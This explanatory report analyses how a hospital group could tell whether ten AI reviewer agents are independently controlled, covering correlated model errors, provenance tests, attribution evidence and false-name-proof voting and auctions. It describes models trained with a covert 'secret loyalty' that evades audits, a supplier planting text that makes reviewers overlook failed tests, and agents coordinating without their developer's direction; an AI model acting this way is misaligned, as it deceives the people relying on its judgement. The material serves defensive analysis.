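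Registration is also voluntary on the open internet. A company that sells agents can register its own but has no incentive to register anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable organization to register theirs. If the hospital group accepts only registered reviewers, it may struggle to find ten.

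## Do agents with separate owners count as independent if they run the same model?

Suppose a registrar has confirmed that ten different firms own the ten glove reviewers, and the firms have made no deal with one another. If all ten reviewers run the same model, the hospital group has two reasons to worry. The reviewers may all misread the same safety notice, in which case ten approvals are worth little more than one. The company that makes the model may also be able to steer every reviewer at once. Researchers have measured shared mistakes in hundreds of models, but they know much less about deliberate steering because a supplier that rarely does it leaves little to measure.

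### Making the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both answer correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time, but the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the wrong answers of 349 models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

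Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5 points. Good models from rival companies therefore tend to make similar mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure called CAPA, which has the form

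(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two models of that accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. For example, two reviewers that each judge 90% of suppliers correctly would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, the measure is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than accuracy explains, and 1 means complete agreement. (The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

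Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine models grade other models' answers. All nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes matched their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An agent that checks another agent's review may therefore miss the errors it would have made itself.

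### How many voices ten reviewers are worth

If n reviewers have errors of equal variance s², and every pair of reviewers has error correlation r, their average error has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average error of m independent reviewers has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of independent voices:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the example above, r is also 0.5, because the two measures coincide for yes-or-no verdicts by equally accurate reviewers. Ten such reviewers are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent reviewers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r = 2. The formula describes how much averaging reduces error and shows when extra reviewers stop helping, but it doesn't directly give the error rate of a majority vote.

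*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A simulation of independent judges with the same individual weaknesses reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors may be defensible, since the right answer was whatever most of the 100 people chose.

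Agents that run the same model tend to make more similar errors than agents that run different models. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested four small models on pairs of answers, one true and one false. Copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for different models. At those rates, ten agents running the same model are worth about 1.4 independent agents, and ten running different models about 2.2. Increasing the number of copies from five to forty did not noticeably change accuracy. Part of the cause was training on the answers that people prefer, which raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44, so ten owners who write different instructions may make their agents somewhat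 more independent even with a shared model. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which probably makes all these correlations higher than on other subjects.

The effective number also depends on the task. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only about two votes when picking the right label, but did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people when reproducing the spread of human opinion.

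Studies of other subjects have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Correlations between forecasting errors overstate the problem somewhat, because even two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount when it doesn't happen.

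### Shared blind spots or hard questions

It is unclear whether using models from different companies makes agents more independent. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no benefit from separate ancestry. Shared errors exceeded chance by 10.3 percentage points for models with a common ancestor and by 11.6 points for the rest. Begin and colleagues found a large difference, but they compared different models with identical copies.

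Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question whether the excess agreement is real, because even unrelated models will both fail on hard questions and succeed on easy ones. When they estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers on the same two leaderboards, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

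But difficulty depends on who is taking the test. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation reappeared as other companies' models were added. A question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks simply hard until a different kind of model answers it easily. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Some questions that people find easy are hard for language models, which may be why Kohli, who measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

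The hospital group should trust its reviewers' votes less if they tend to fail together, even if it doesn't know why they do. The reason matters when the group tries to fix the problem. A second model may catch a notice that the first one misreads, but no choice of models helps if the supplier's accounts are forged well enough to fool them all. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI traders, separates correlation due to shared models from correlation due to shared information, and shows that the latter remains even if agents use models from many providers. Letting reviewers read one another's posts adds a third source of correlation, the conformity seen in the debate experiments.

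### Finding out whether agents share a model

Matching mistakes can reveal a shared model. On the Helm benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. More systematic tests have since been developed.

The strongest tests of whether two models are related compare their *weights*, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. A developer starts with random numbers, arranged in layers of thousands of interchangeable units. There is no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in another that started from different random numbers. *Fine-tuning*, which is further training for a particular use, adjusts the units but leaves them in place. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues,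 2025) matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matching units are in the same positions. This method identified every related pair among 21 models, even though one of them had been fine-tuned on 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount in its original training.

A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which needn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues' second test works even after shuffling or retraining layers, but its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee. Both tests check for common ancestry, not common mistakes. Two models that start from different random numbers count as independent even if they learn from the same text or one learns to imitate the other's answers. The hospital group could therefore get a result of "independent" for two models that misread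 the same notices.

Vendors of closed models don't release their weights, so the group would usually have to rely on the models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a test based on the observation that a fine-tuned model's answers stay close to its parent's. In *Stemma* (2026), Zhang, Safronov and Martin look for multiple-choice questions on which a model firmly prefers a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose. In one demonstration with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned relative kept 39 of the original model's choices, while an unrelated model matched 10, the number expected from guessing among four options. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a simpler method, which is to ask for a one-token answer many times and compare how often each answer appears.

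These tests are harder to use on agents than on bare models. A reviewer agent may refuse to discuss anything except suppliers. An operator who expects a test can also send the test questions to a different model. Stemma's results assume that nobody does this.

A reviewer's owner may not know which model is answering. A service can advertise one model and quietly send some requests to a cheaper one, a practice that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. If ten owners paid for ten different models, but their services all used the same cheap substitute, the reviewers would be less varied than the owners intended.

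*API-TAIL* (2026) can detect when a service substitutes another model for the one it advertises, even if it does so for only some requests. The auditor runs the advertised model privately and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest services use different settings, which make all the answers a little more or less surprising. The method adjusts for this shift, then counts the answers that are still very surprising.

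| Test | What the tester needs | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both models' weights | Found all 69 related pairs out of 210; the tester chooses the false-alarm rate |
| Stemma | One model's probabilities for each next token, and text answers from the other | Missed 12.2% of related models, including fine-tuned ones, with 1% false alarms |
| *One Token Is Enough* | One-token answers from both models | 7.3% misses and 7.3% false matches; identified a model's family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance |
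| *API-TAIL* | The advertised model's weights and 200 text answers | At most 6.9% false alarms; when 10% of requests went elsewhere, caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials |

If all ten reviewers ran different models, a test with a 7.3% false-match rate would wrongly link about three of their 45 pairs, so the group would need to confirm any match with a second test. The auditing method did worst when a service substituted the previous release of the same model. In one such trial, it caught no cases when 10% of requests went to the older release, and only 7% of cases when 25% did. The method also can't check closed models, because the auditor must have the weights.

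### When the nodes check one another

Gaia is a network in which individuals run AI models on their own computers and sell access to them. The computers, or nodes, form groups called domains, and every node in a domain is supposed to run the same model with the same reference documents. A popular domain can have more than 1,000 nodes. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect nodes that run something else.

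Checkers called validators ask every node in a domain the same questions. Software turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. A node whose lists are far from the other nodes' lists is flagged and can lose its rewards, its place in the domain or its deposit.

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. They report that the models' average answers were 32 to 65 times further apart than the scatter within any one model. That ratio is misleading because the distance adds up differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average per number. On the same scale, a typical answer from the most variable model is about √1536 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.24 from that model's own average, while the averages of different models are 0.16 to 0.31 apart. One answer would therefore often not be enough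 to identify the model. Averaging 25 answers cuts the scatter to about 0.05, which is small enough for the method to work.

The larger problem is that the check relies on most nodes being honest, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose seven nodes in a domain of ten give one kind of answer and three give another. The check flags the three, which is right if the seven are honest and run the required model. But the answers would look just as divided if one operator ran a cheap model on seven nodes and three honest owners ran the required one, and the check would then penalize the honest owners. Because the check only compares nodes with one another, it can't show whether most of them are honest.

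The domain's owner specifies the exact model file, so a validator could run its own copy and compare every node with it to determine which ones run the required model. The network would then depend on the validator instead of the majority. One person could still own every node and pass this check by running the required model on all of them.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

A model can also favour someone on purpose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a *secret loyalty* as a disposition to covertly advance a particular party's interests while appearing to work normally. Unlike a model with a simple backdoor, in which a fixed trigger sets off a fixed behaviour, a loyal model could act in many situations and in ways nobody specified beforehand.

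Companies and governments use a small number of models for a great deal of important work. Whoever controls a model's training shapes how it behaves, and nobody can yet read all of its tendencies from its weights. A developer, or an intruder with access to the training, might therefore be able to build in a loyalty that every copy would carry. In the glove example, the model might judge suppliers fairly except when one manufacturer was competing. This could happen even if all ten owners were honest and gave their agents proper instructions. Remote attestation wouldn't expose the loyalty, because it would only confirm that each machine was running the expected model, and the loyalty would be part of that model.

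The evidence so far comes from models built for research. The same 2026 study produced the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty, and its main result was that such a loyalty can escape audits that rely only on questions and answers. Researchers had earlier uncovered some hidden objectives in other test models under controlled conditions. None of this work shows that a company has sold a model with a secret loyalty. Measuring error correlations wouldn't help much, because a model that cheats only for one manufacturer in a thousand would behave normally in almost every test.

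Using models from competing vendors can keep any one vendor from controlling the vote. If eight of the ten reviewers use one vendor's model, a loyalty in that model decides the vote. If the reviewers are split three, three, two and two among four vendors' models, no vendor has a majority, and three approvals against seven rejections might prompt someone to investigate. This protection requires models that are really separate. Two brands may sell the same model or fine-tune the same free one, and it is uncertain whether fine-tuning would remove a loyalty. Running a downloaded model privately stops its developer from changing it later, but doesn't remove a loyalty already trained into it.

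Outside audits are the other common response. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to evaluate their own models for bias, but argues that governments still need independent oversight of the models they buy. It also concedes that such audits can easily become political because people disagree about what counts as neutral. Auditors who can inspect the weights and training data have more evidence than those who can only ask questions, but developers would have to give them access.

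### When a shared model matters as much as a shared operator

For honest mistakes, sharing a model can matter more than sharing an owner. In the first comparison of glove reviewers, eight of the ten firms' reviewers ran one vendor's model and two ran another's, while the single firm used models from four vendors. With Begin and colleagues' correlations of 0.68 for the same model and 0.40 for different ones, the ten firms' reviewers are equivalent to about 1.6 independent reviewers. The single firm's are equivalent to about 2.0 if it splits them three, three, two and two among the vendors. The exact figures would differ for other models and tasks, but if everyone is honest, the hospital group could get slightly better advice from the single firm.

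The owner matters more than the model when somebody wants to cheat, because a single firm that owns the agents only has to edit their instructions. A model vendor would have to alter a product that many other customers use, and would risk its whole business over a glove contract. That risk is smaller if the vendor can target particular customers or has built a loyalty into the model that rarely shows. In those cases, the group should treat the shared model as a form of common control. When the group splits a secret, a shared model matters only if the agents let the model see their shares or decide when to release them.

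An outsider can also exploit a shared model without controlling any of the agents. If the glove supplier finds a sentence that reliably makes the model overlook a failed safety test, it can put that sentence in its accounts, and ten reviewers with separate, honest owners may all approve the supplier.

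## What information is needed, and how should it be weighed?

Most of the evidence about who controls the ten glove reviewers belongs to companies that the hospital group has never dealt with. The group can read the reviews and note when they appear, but it needs help to learn who logs in, who pays and who writes the instructions.

### Who can see what

| Information | Who normally has it | What it can show |
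|---|---|---|
| Public messages | Everyone | Common control, if the agents reveal something only one operator knew; never separate control |
| Precise timing | The platform; outsiders see only the times it publishes | A shared script or timetable, which may have several users |
| Platform logs (logins, devices, network addresses) | The platform | Accounts that one person or office uses |
| Payment records | Banks, exchanges, model vendors and hosting companies; everyone, on a public blockchain | A common payer, unless the payer is a business with many customers |
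| Model access | The vendor, or anyone if the weights are public | A shared model and sometimes a hidden preference, but not who owns the agents |
| The operator's own records | The operator, and any auditor or court that can demand them | Who writes the instructions and holds the keys; the best evidence of separate control, if the records are complete |
| Power to intervene | Platforms, hosting companies, vendors and police; the hospital group controls only the files it sends | Which agents depend on the thing that changed |

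A company that runs agents for its customers can see all the agents' inputs and outputs, as Chan and colleagues explain, while a bank or booking site sees only the requests that reach it. But some vendors promise business customers not to log their conversations, and under its version of that promise, Google kept logs for 72 hours. If the hospital group becomes suspicious a week after the vote, the most useful records may be gone.

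The records are also scattered. A firm that rents ten machines from ten hosting companies looks to each of them like a customer with one machine, so somebody has to combine the records. Chan and colleagues mention that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission does this for large traders, collecting identifying details so that it can combine data from one trader's accounts at several brokers. Glove reviewers have no such regulator. The hospital group could still ask each vendor, for example, whether any of the ten reviewers share a payer, without asking for names. A "yes" would be valuable, but a "no" would cover only that vendor's customers, and a firm with several bank cards could get a "no" from every vendor.

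Proof that agents share an owner doesn't show whether the owner told them what to do. For example, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) attributed about 18,000 wiki posts to OpenAI's agents, which were coordinating without the company's direction.

### Changing something and seeing who responds

Agents can behave alike for many reasons, including coincidence and a shared timetable. An investigator can test for these two by changing one thing at a randomly chosen moment. If the agents all start to behave differently soon after the change, neither is a likely explanation.

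| Test | Response that suggests a link | Other explanations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend reviewer four | Reviewer seven stops as well, or a near-copy of reviewer four appears | Reviewer seven was answering reviewer four's posts, or its owner took fright | Suspend an unrelated reviewer at another time and compare |
| Change a harmless detail in the file sent to reviewer four | Reviewer seven repeats the detail | Reviewer seven read it in a public review, or two owners share notes | Send the detail privately, and check that reviewer four hasn't published it |
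| Cut off a hosting company or a region | Several reviewers go quiet | They are separate customers in the same place | Watch other customers there whose owners are known |

Operators often prepare for suspensions. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) examined 7,973 Twitter accounts that resembled ones Twitter had removed for links to the AKP, Turkey's governing party. The operators seem to have opened backup accounts in advance. After a suspension, they opened replacements so similar to the old accounts that followers could easily find them. Such a replacement is good evidence that one party ran both accounts, but it doesn't link two different agents in a network, such as reviewer four and reviewer seven.

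Suspending every account at once is a poor test of whether one party controls them. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied police action against websites that sell DDoS attacks, which flood a victim's site with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 police seized the domains of 48 of these services. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 services, and all of them returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The quick returns don't show that one party ran all 11, because every owner had lost a site on the same day and had the same reason to hurry.

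The services also had connections unrelated to ownership. Some small services passed their customers' orders to a larger one, so losing it could stop them too. Forty of the 49 domains in the first wave came from one registrar, Namecheap, which sells domains to the general public. A lack of response can be equally misleading. One customer's software kept sending orders to a seized service for months, perhaps because nobody had noticed the seizure.

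Moltbook's agents share an input, a checklist that they fetch. Around 1 March 2026 the site rewrote it and added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616. The agents had many different owners, so their joint response is evidence of another layer of control rather than of a common owner. Whoever edits the checklist can change what thousands of agents do.

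Another change to Moltbook's instructions shows why a test needs a comparison. On 14 February the site told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community. Cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that total posts fell by about 80%. If cryptocurrency posts had fallen at that same rate, about 4,700 a day would have remained, so the instruction may explain only about 560 of the nearly 19,900 daily posts that disappeared.

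*Difference-in-differences* is a standard way to make this comparison:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group.

In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied a feature that displays where an account is based. Over 21 weeks, they followed 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. They compared accounts whose displayed location didn't match their claim with accounts whose location did. Relative to the matching accounts, the mismatched accounts cut their posting by 13.1%, and those the feature placed in Africa cut it by 29.2%. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both groups equally, such as a quiet week for news, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the feature.

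This drop could have happened without a single operator, because anyone who had been lying about their location had a reason to post less once readers could see where they were. Chuai and colleagues found no distinctive party leaning among the mismatched accounts, which looked at least as much like cross-border fraud as foreign political influence.

### Accounts that went quiet when Iran did

Iran's internet shutdowns provided a test of the third kind. UK Defence Journal, a British news site, tracked a group of X accounts that posed as supporters of Scottish independence. All of them stopped posting during Iran's blackout in June 2025 and resumed only when the connection returned. In January 2026 several supposedly Scottish accounts fell silent again. One of them, "jake", last posted on 8 January, and *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) dates the start of a blackout of about ten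 days to the same day.

A genuine Scottish campaigner has no obvious reason to stop posting when Iran loses its internet connection. But the June silence came just after Israel attacked Iran, so the operators might have stopped because of the war rather than the blackout. Cyabra, an Israeli company that analyses disinformation, dated the silence of a larger network to the first strikes. The January shutdown helps to separate the two explanations because it came during domestic unrest rather than an attack from abroad.

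How an investigator chooses the accounts also matters. Suppose 10,000 genuine accounts post about Scottish independence, and 2% of them start a ten-day break on any given day. Someone who searches for silent accounts after a blackout begins will find 200 genuine ones that seem to have stopped together. The investigator should list the suspects before the blackout and compare them with equally busy accounts whose owners are known to live in Scotland. UK Defence Journal had been following some of the suspect accounts before the blackout, which helps, but its January article doesn't report how many ordinary Scottish accounts also went quiet.

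An investigator also has to know exactly which networks the authorities cut. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that several networks that appeared to survive a shutdown had never been subject to it, because their traffic went through foreign carriers. Parts of the state's own network also stayed reachable. An account that keeps posting through a blackout could therefore still be run from Iran.

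Later evidence supported the Iranian connection. In November 2025, X's location feature showed that the accounts used Iran's App Store while sending traffic through servers in the Netherlands, according to Iran International's *X feature exposes Iranian-run pro-Scottish independence accounts* (2025). A person can easily hide a network address this way but forget that the app store also indicates a location.

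All of this is strong evidence that the accounts were in Iran, but a national blackout would also silence eighty unconnected Iranians, so the case for a single operator depends on other evidence. *Hiding under the kilt*, a Clemson University report, describes more than 80 accounts that used coordinated hashtags and had posted about 250,000 messages since late 2021. The report attributes them to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or someone acting for it.

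Evidence about the accounts does not apply to everyone who shares their opinions. The New Arab's *UK says pro-indy Scotland X accounts went silent as Iran cut net* (2026) reports that Angus Robertson, a minister in Scotland's government, rejected earlier claims of this kind and warned against smearing independence supporters. In polls, around half of Scottish voters support independence.

### Repeating the test

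A single interruption can coincide with many other events, but coincidence is a much less plausible explanation when interruptions are repeated at random times. Companies use *switchback experiments*, which repeatedly turn a change on and off and compare the periods with and without it.

Suppose the review board divides a day into ten one-hour periods, picks five at random and pauses reviewer four during those five. Reviewer seven is quiet for exactly the same five hours. There are 252 ways to choose five hours out of ten, so an unconnected reviewer that is quiet for five hours has a 1 in 252 chance of matching. The board is watching nine other reviewers, so the chance of at least one accidental match could be as high as 9 in 252, or 3.6%. With twenty periods and ten pauses, there are 184,756 possible schedules, and accidental matches are no longer a concern.

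The test periods have to be long enough for a response to appear and fade. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) analysed tests that switched every 56 minutes and estimated how the effect built up minute by minute after each switch. A reviewer that wakes every four hours would need much longer periods than one that answers immediately.

Pausing reviewer four at random times rules out coincidence, but reviewer seven might still depend on reviewer four's posts without sharing its owner. A careful operator who notices the pauses can also keep reviewer seven running normally, so a lack of response doesn't show that the two have separate owners. Because pausing agents harms honest owners, it is better to begin with harmless changes to the files the agents receive.

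### Combining the clues

A likelihood ratio above 1 is evidence of common control. It combines with an earlier suspicion through *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the hospital group thinks there is a 10% chance that one party controls at least six of the ten reviewers, enough to decide the vote. The odds are 0.1 / 0.9, or 1 to 9. The group then discovers that six reviewers post within seconds of one another, and that one account sent all six their first coins. Suppose matching times like these occur in 60% of groups under common control and 3% of groups with separate owners, so the timing has a likelihood ratio of 20. Shared funding occurs in 50% and 10% of them, a ratio of 5. If the two signals are independent, the new odds are

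1/9 × 20 × 5 ≈ 11.1,

which is a probability of about 92%.

However, a hosting platform could produce both signals if it wakes all its customers' agents on one timetable and pays their first fees from one account. Many separately owned groups with matching times would then be that platform's customers, so they would also be unusually likely to share funding. If 40% of them do, instead of 10%, the shared funding multiplies the odds by only 50/40 = 1.25 once the timing is taken into account. Together the two signals multiply the odds by 20 × 1.25 = 25, and the probability is about 74%.

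The next step is to find out whether the six reviewers use such a platform. The funding regains most of its value as evidence if they don't, but if they do, the timing also loses much of its value.

The same mistake is easy to make with real accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that promoted one politician with identical content, posted within five minutes of one another and linked to the same website. A single scheduling tool could produce all three signals, so multiplying three large ratios would count that tool three times. In the Scottish case, the silence and the Iranian App Store both follow from being in Iran, so together they add little evidence of a single operator.

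The estimated chance that separately owned agents match has to account for every innocent cause of a match. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that fans and trolls coordinate even though each is a separate person. It cites research that found little or no correlation between whether accounts coordinate and whether they are automated.

These figures are also uncertain. If the 3% comes from three matches among 100 groups known to have separate owners, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. That alone would put the final probability anywhere from about 49% to 93%, even with the correction for the hosting platform. The starting suspicion matters just as much:

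| Suspicion before the evidence | After evidence worth 25 | After evidence worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 74% | 92% |
| 50% | 96% | 99% |

A group that can't agree on a starting figure can calculate the result for several and see whether its decision changes.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an investigator offers to look for a hidden controller. The search exposes one 30% of the time when there is one, and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when there isn't. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, which raises a 10% suspicion to about 77%. Finding nothing has a ratio of

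0.70 / 0.99 ≈ 0.71,

which lowers the suspicion only to about 7%. Most hidden controllers would have passed the search too.

Repeating the same kind of search has limited value, because an operator careful enough to defeat one search will probably defeat the next. If the searches were independent, seven clean results would bring the suspicion below 1%. But suppose 40% of hidden controllers can defeat every search of this kind and each search catches half of the rest, so that each search still catches 30% overall. Then, ignoring false alarms, even an unlimited number of clean searches could lower the suspicion only to about 4%. To lower it further, the group would need a different kind of information, such as bank records instead of another study of writing style.

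### When to rely on the reviewers

How sure the hospital group needs to be depends on what it could gain or lose. Let p be the probability of common control. Suppose that relying on the reviewers gains the group 10 if they are separate and loses it 50 if they aren't, compared with ignoring them. Relying on them pays on average when

10 × (1 − p) > 50 × p,

which means p must be below 10/60, or about 17%. In general, the limit is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The loss should be an average over honest and dishonest controllers, since some of them would give good advice.

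At a 74% chance of secret control, the group should not rely on the reviewers. At 7% it should, as it should have at 10% before the search, so a clean result doesn't change its decision. The search is still worth paying for because an alarm would have changed it. Relying on the reviewers without a search is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. Searching first and relying on them only after a clean result is worth 0.891 × 10 − 0.07 × 50 ≈ 5.4 on average. If the units are thousands of dollars, the group could pay up to about $1,400 for the search.

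A platform deciding whether to ban the reviewers needs a higher probability. If banning a hidden operator gains 10 and banning honest owners loses 50, the platform should ban them only when p is above 50/60, or about 83%. The 74% that is enough for the hospital group to disregard the votes is therefore too low for the platform to remove the accounts.

The limit is much stricter for the key to the group's patient records. If sharing the key among separate holders gains 10, but giving it to a single hidden owner loses 1,000, p must be below about 1%, but in the example above, no number of clean searches could bring p below 4%.

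## What can a relying party do when it cannot tell?

The hospital group could not safely hand out the key to its patient records, however many searches found no sign of a hidden owner. But it can also change the arrangement so that a hidden owner gains less from having several names or does less harm with them. Such changes reduce accuracy, cost money or turn away honest newcomers.

### Auctions in which a second name doesn't pay

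Rules are *false-name-proof* if nobody can do better by taking part under several names than by taking part once and telling the truth. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies this property in auctions that sell several items at once.

Their main example can be restated with two hospitals bidding for two pallets of gloves. Hospital A would pay $7,000 for either pallet and $14,000 for both. Hospital B would pay $12,000 for both but nothing for just one. The standard auction for such cases gives the goods to the buyers who value them most and charges each winner the value that the other buyers lose because it took part. Hospital A wins both pallets and pays $12,000, because without it hospital B would have won gloves it values at that amount.

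Now suppose hospital A bids under two names, offering 7 for a different pallet under each. Both bids win. Without the first bid, hospital B would have won gloves worth 12. With it, the only other winning bid is the second, for a pallet worth 7. Hospital A therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5 for the first pallet. It pays the same for the second, so it gets both for 10.

A bidder using false names can also win goods that another bidder values more. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one bidder values two items together at $80 and another values them together at $100. The first bidder enters under two names, bids $80 for one item under each name, wins both items and pays $40 in total.

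The auctioneer can't charge the two names more, since either would still win with a bid just above 5. It could instead remove the incentive to use two names by charging hospital A only 10 when it bids under one. But then a hospital that values the pair at 11 could claim to value it at 14, and would get for 10 what should have gone to hospital B. Yokoo and colleagues use this dilemma to prove that no false-name-proof auction of this kind always gives the goods to the buyers who value them most.

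An auctioneer can accept that loss and sell both pallets as one lot, at the price of the second-highest bid. Extra names are then useless because there is only one winner. However, two separate hospitals that each want only one pallet and value it at 7 would lose to hospital B's bid of 12. The standard auction is safe if the items are identical and no buyer values an additional item more than the previous one.

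### Votes that hardly count

Voting rules fare much worse. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that treats all options alike and lets nobody gain by voting twice or staying at home. With some fixed probability, each such rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if the voters disagree.

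If the only options are "approve" and "reject", the best such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1. The hospital group would do better to ask one reviewer. If ten independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, all ten are right only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The coin decides nearly all the other cases, so the hospital group gets the right answer about 67% of the time.

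Wagman and Conitzer (2008) recognised in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that voting rules can follow the votes more closely if each extra name costs something. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example in which a tie gives each side a 50% chance of winning, each vote of lead adds one percentage point to the leading side's chance, and a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win. An extra vote is then worth at most 1% of what the voter has at stake, so nobody buys a name that costs more. In a large electorate, leads below 50 are rare, so the majority nearly always wins.

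The rule is useless with only ten reviewers. If the glove contract is worth $100,000 to the supplier and a rented registration costs $20, each vote can raise the chance of approval by only 0.02 percentage points, so ten approvals would raise it from 50% to 50.2%.

Conitzer and Yokoo also describe a way to keep ordinary majority voting and check only some of the voters afterwards. If six reviewers approve and four reject, the hospital group asks five of the six for proof of who they are. It removes any that don't respond and counts again. Once five different people have proved their identity, approval has at least five real supporters, and rejection has at most four. This halves the checking and lets half the reviewers stay anonymous. But the method depends on the proof of identity, so rented registrations would pass.

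### Quadratic voting

Some voting systems reward people for voting under several identities. Under *quadratic voting*, casting v votes takes v² credits, so people with strong views can cast more votes, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. A voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes under one identity, or 100 votes by putting one credit in each of 100 identities.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses this weakness in blockchain organisations that use such rules to restrain large holders. A fee for each identity doesn't cure it. Suppose creating an identity costs 9 credits. The best plan is to put another 9 credits in each, enough for three votes, so that every 18 credits buy three votes:

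| Credits | Votes with one identity | Votes after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1,665 |

The advantage of splitting keeps growing with wealth, and the rich regain the proportional power that the rule was meant to deny them. Selling every vote at the same price removes the reason to split, but it openly lets the richest voter dominate.

### Reputation measured from one's own position

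The group could perhaps trust reviewers whom other reviewers rate highly, depending on how it calculates reputation. A reputation function is *symmetric* if it uses only the pattern of ratings and would give the same scores if everyone swapped names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman's 2005 proof that no symmetric function can resist false identities, although some asymmetric ones can.

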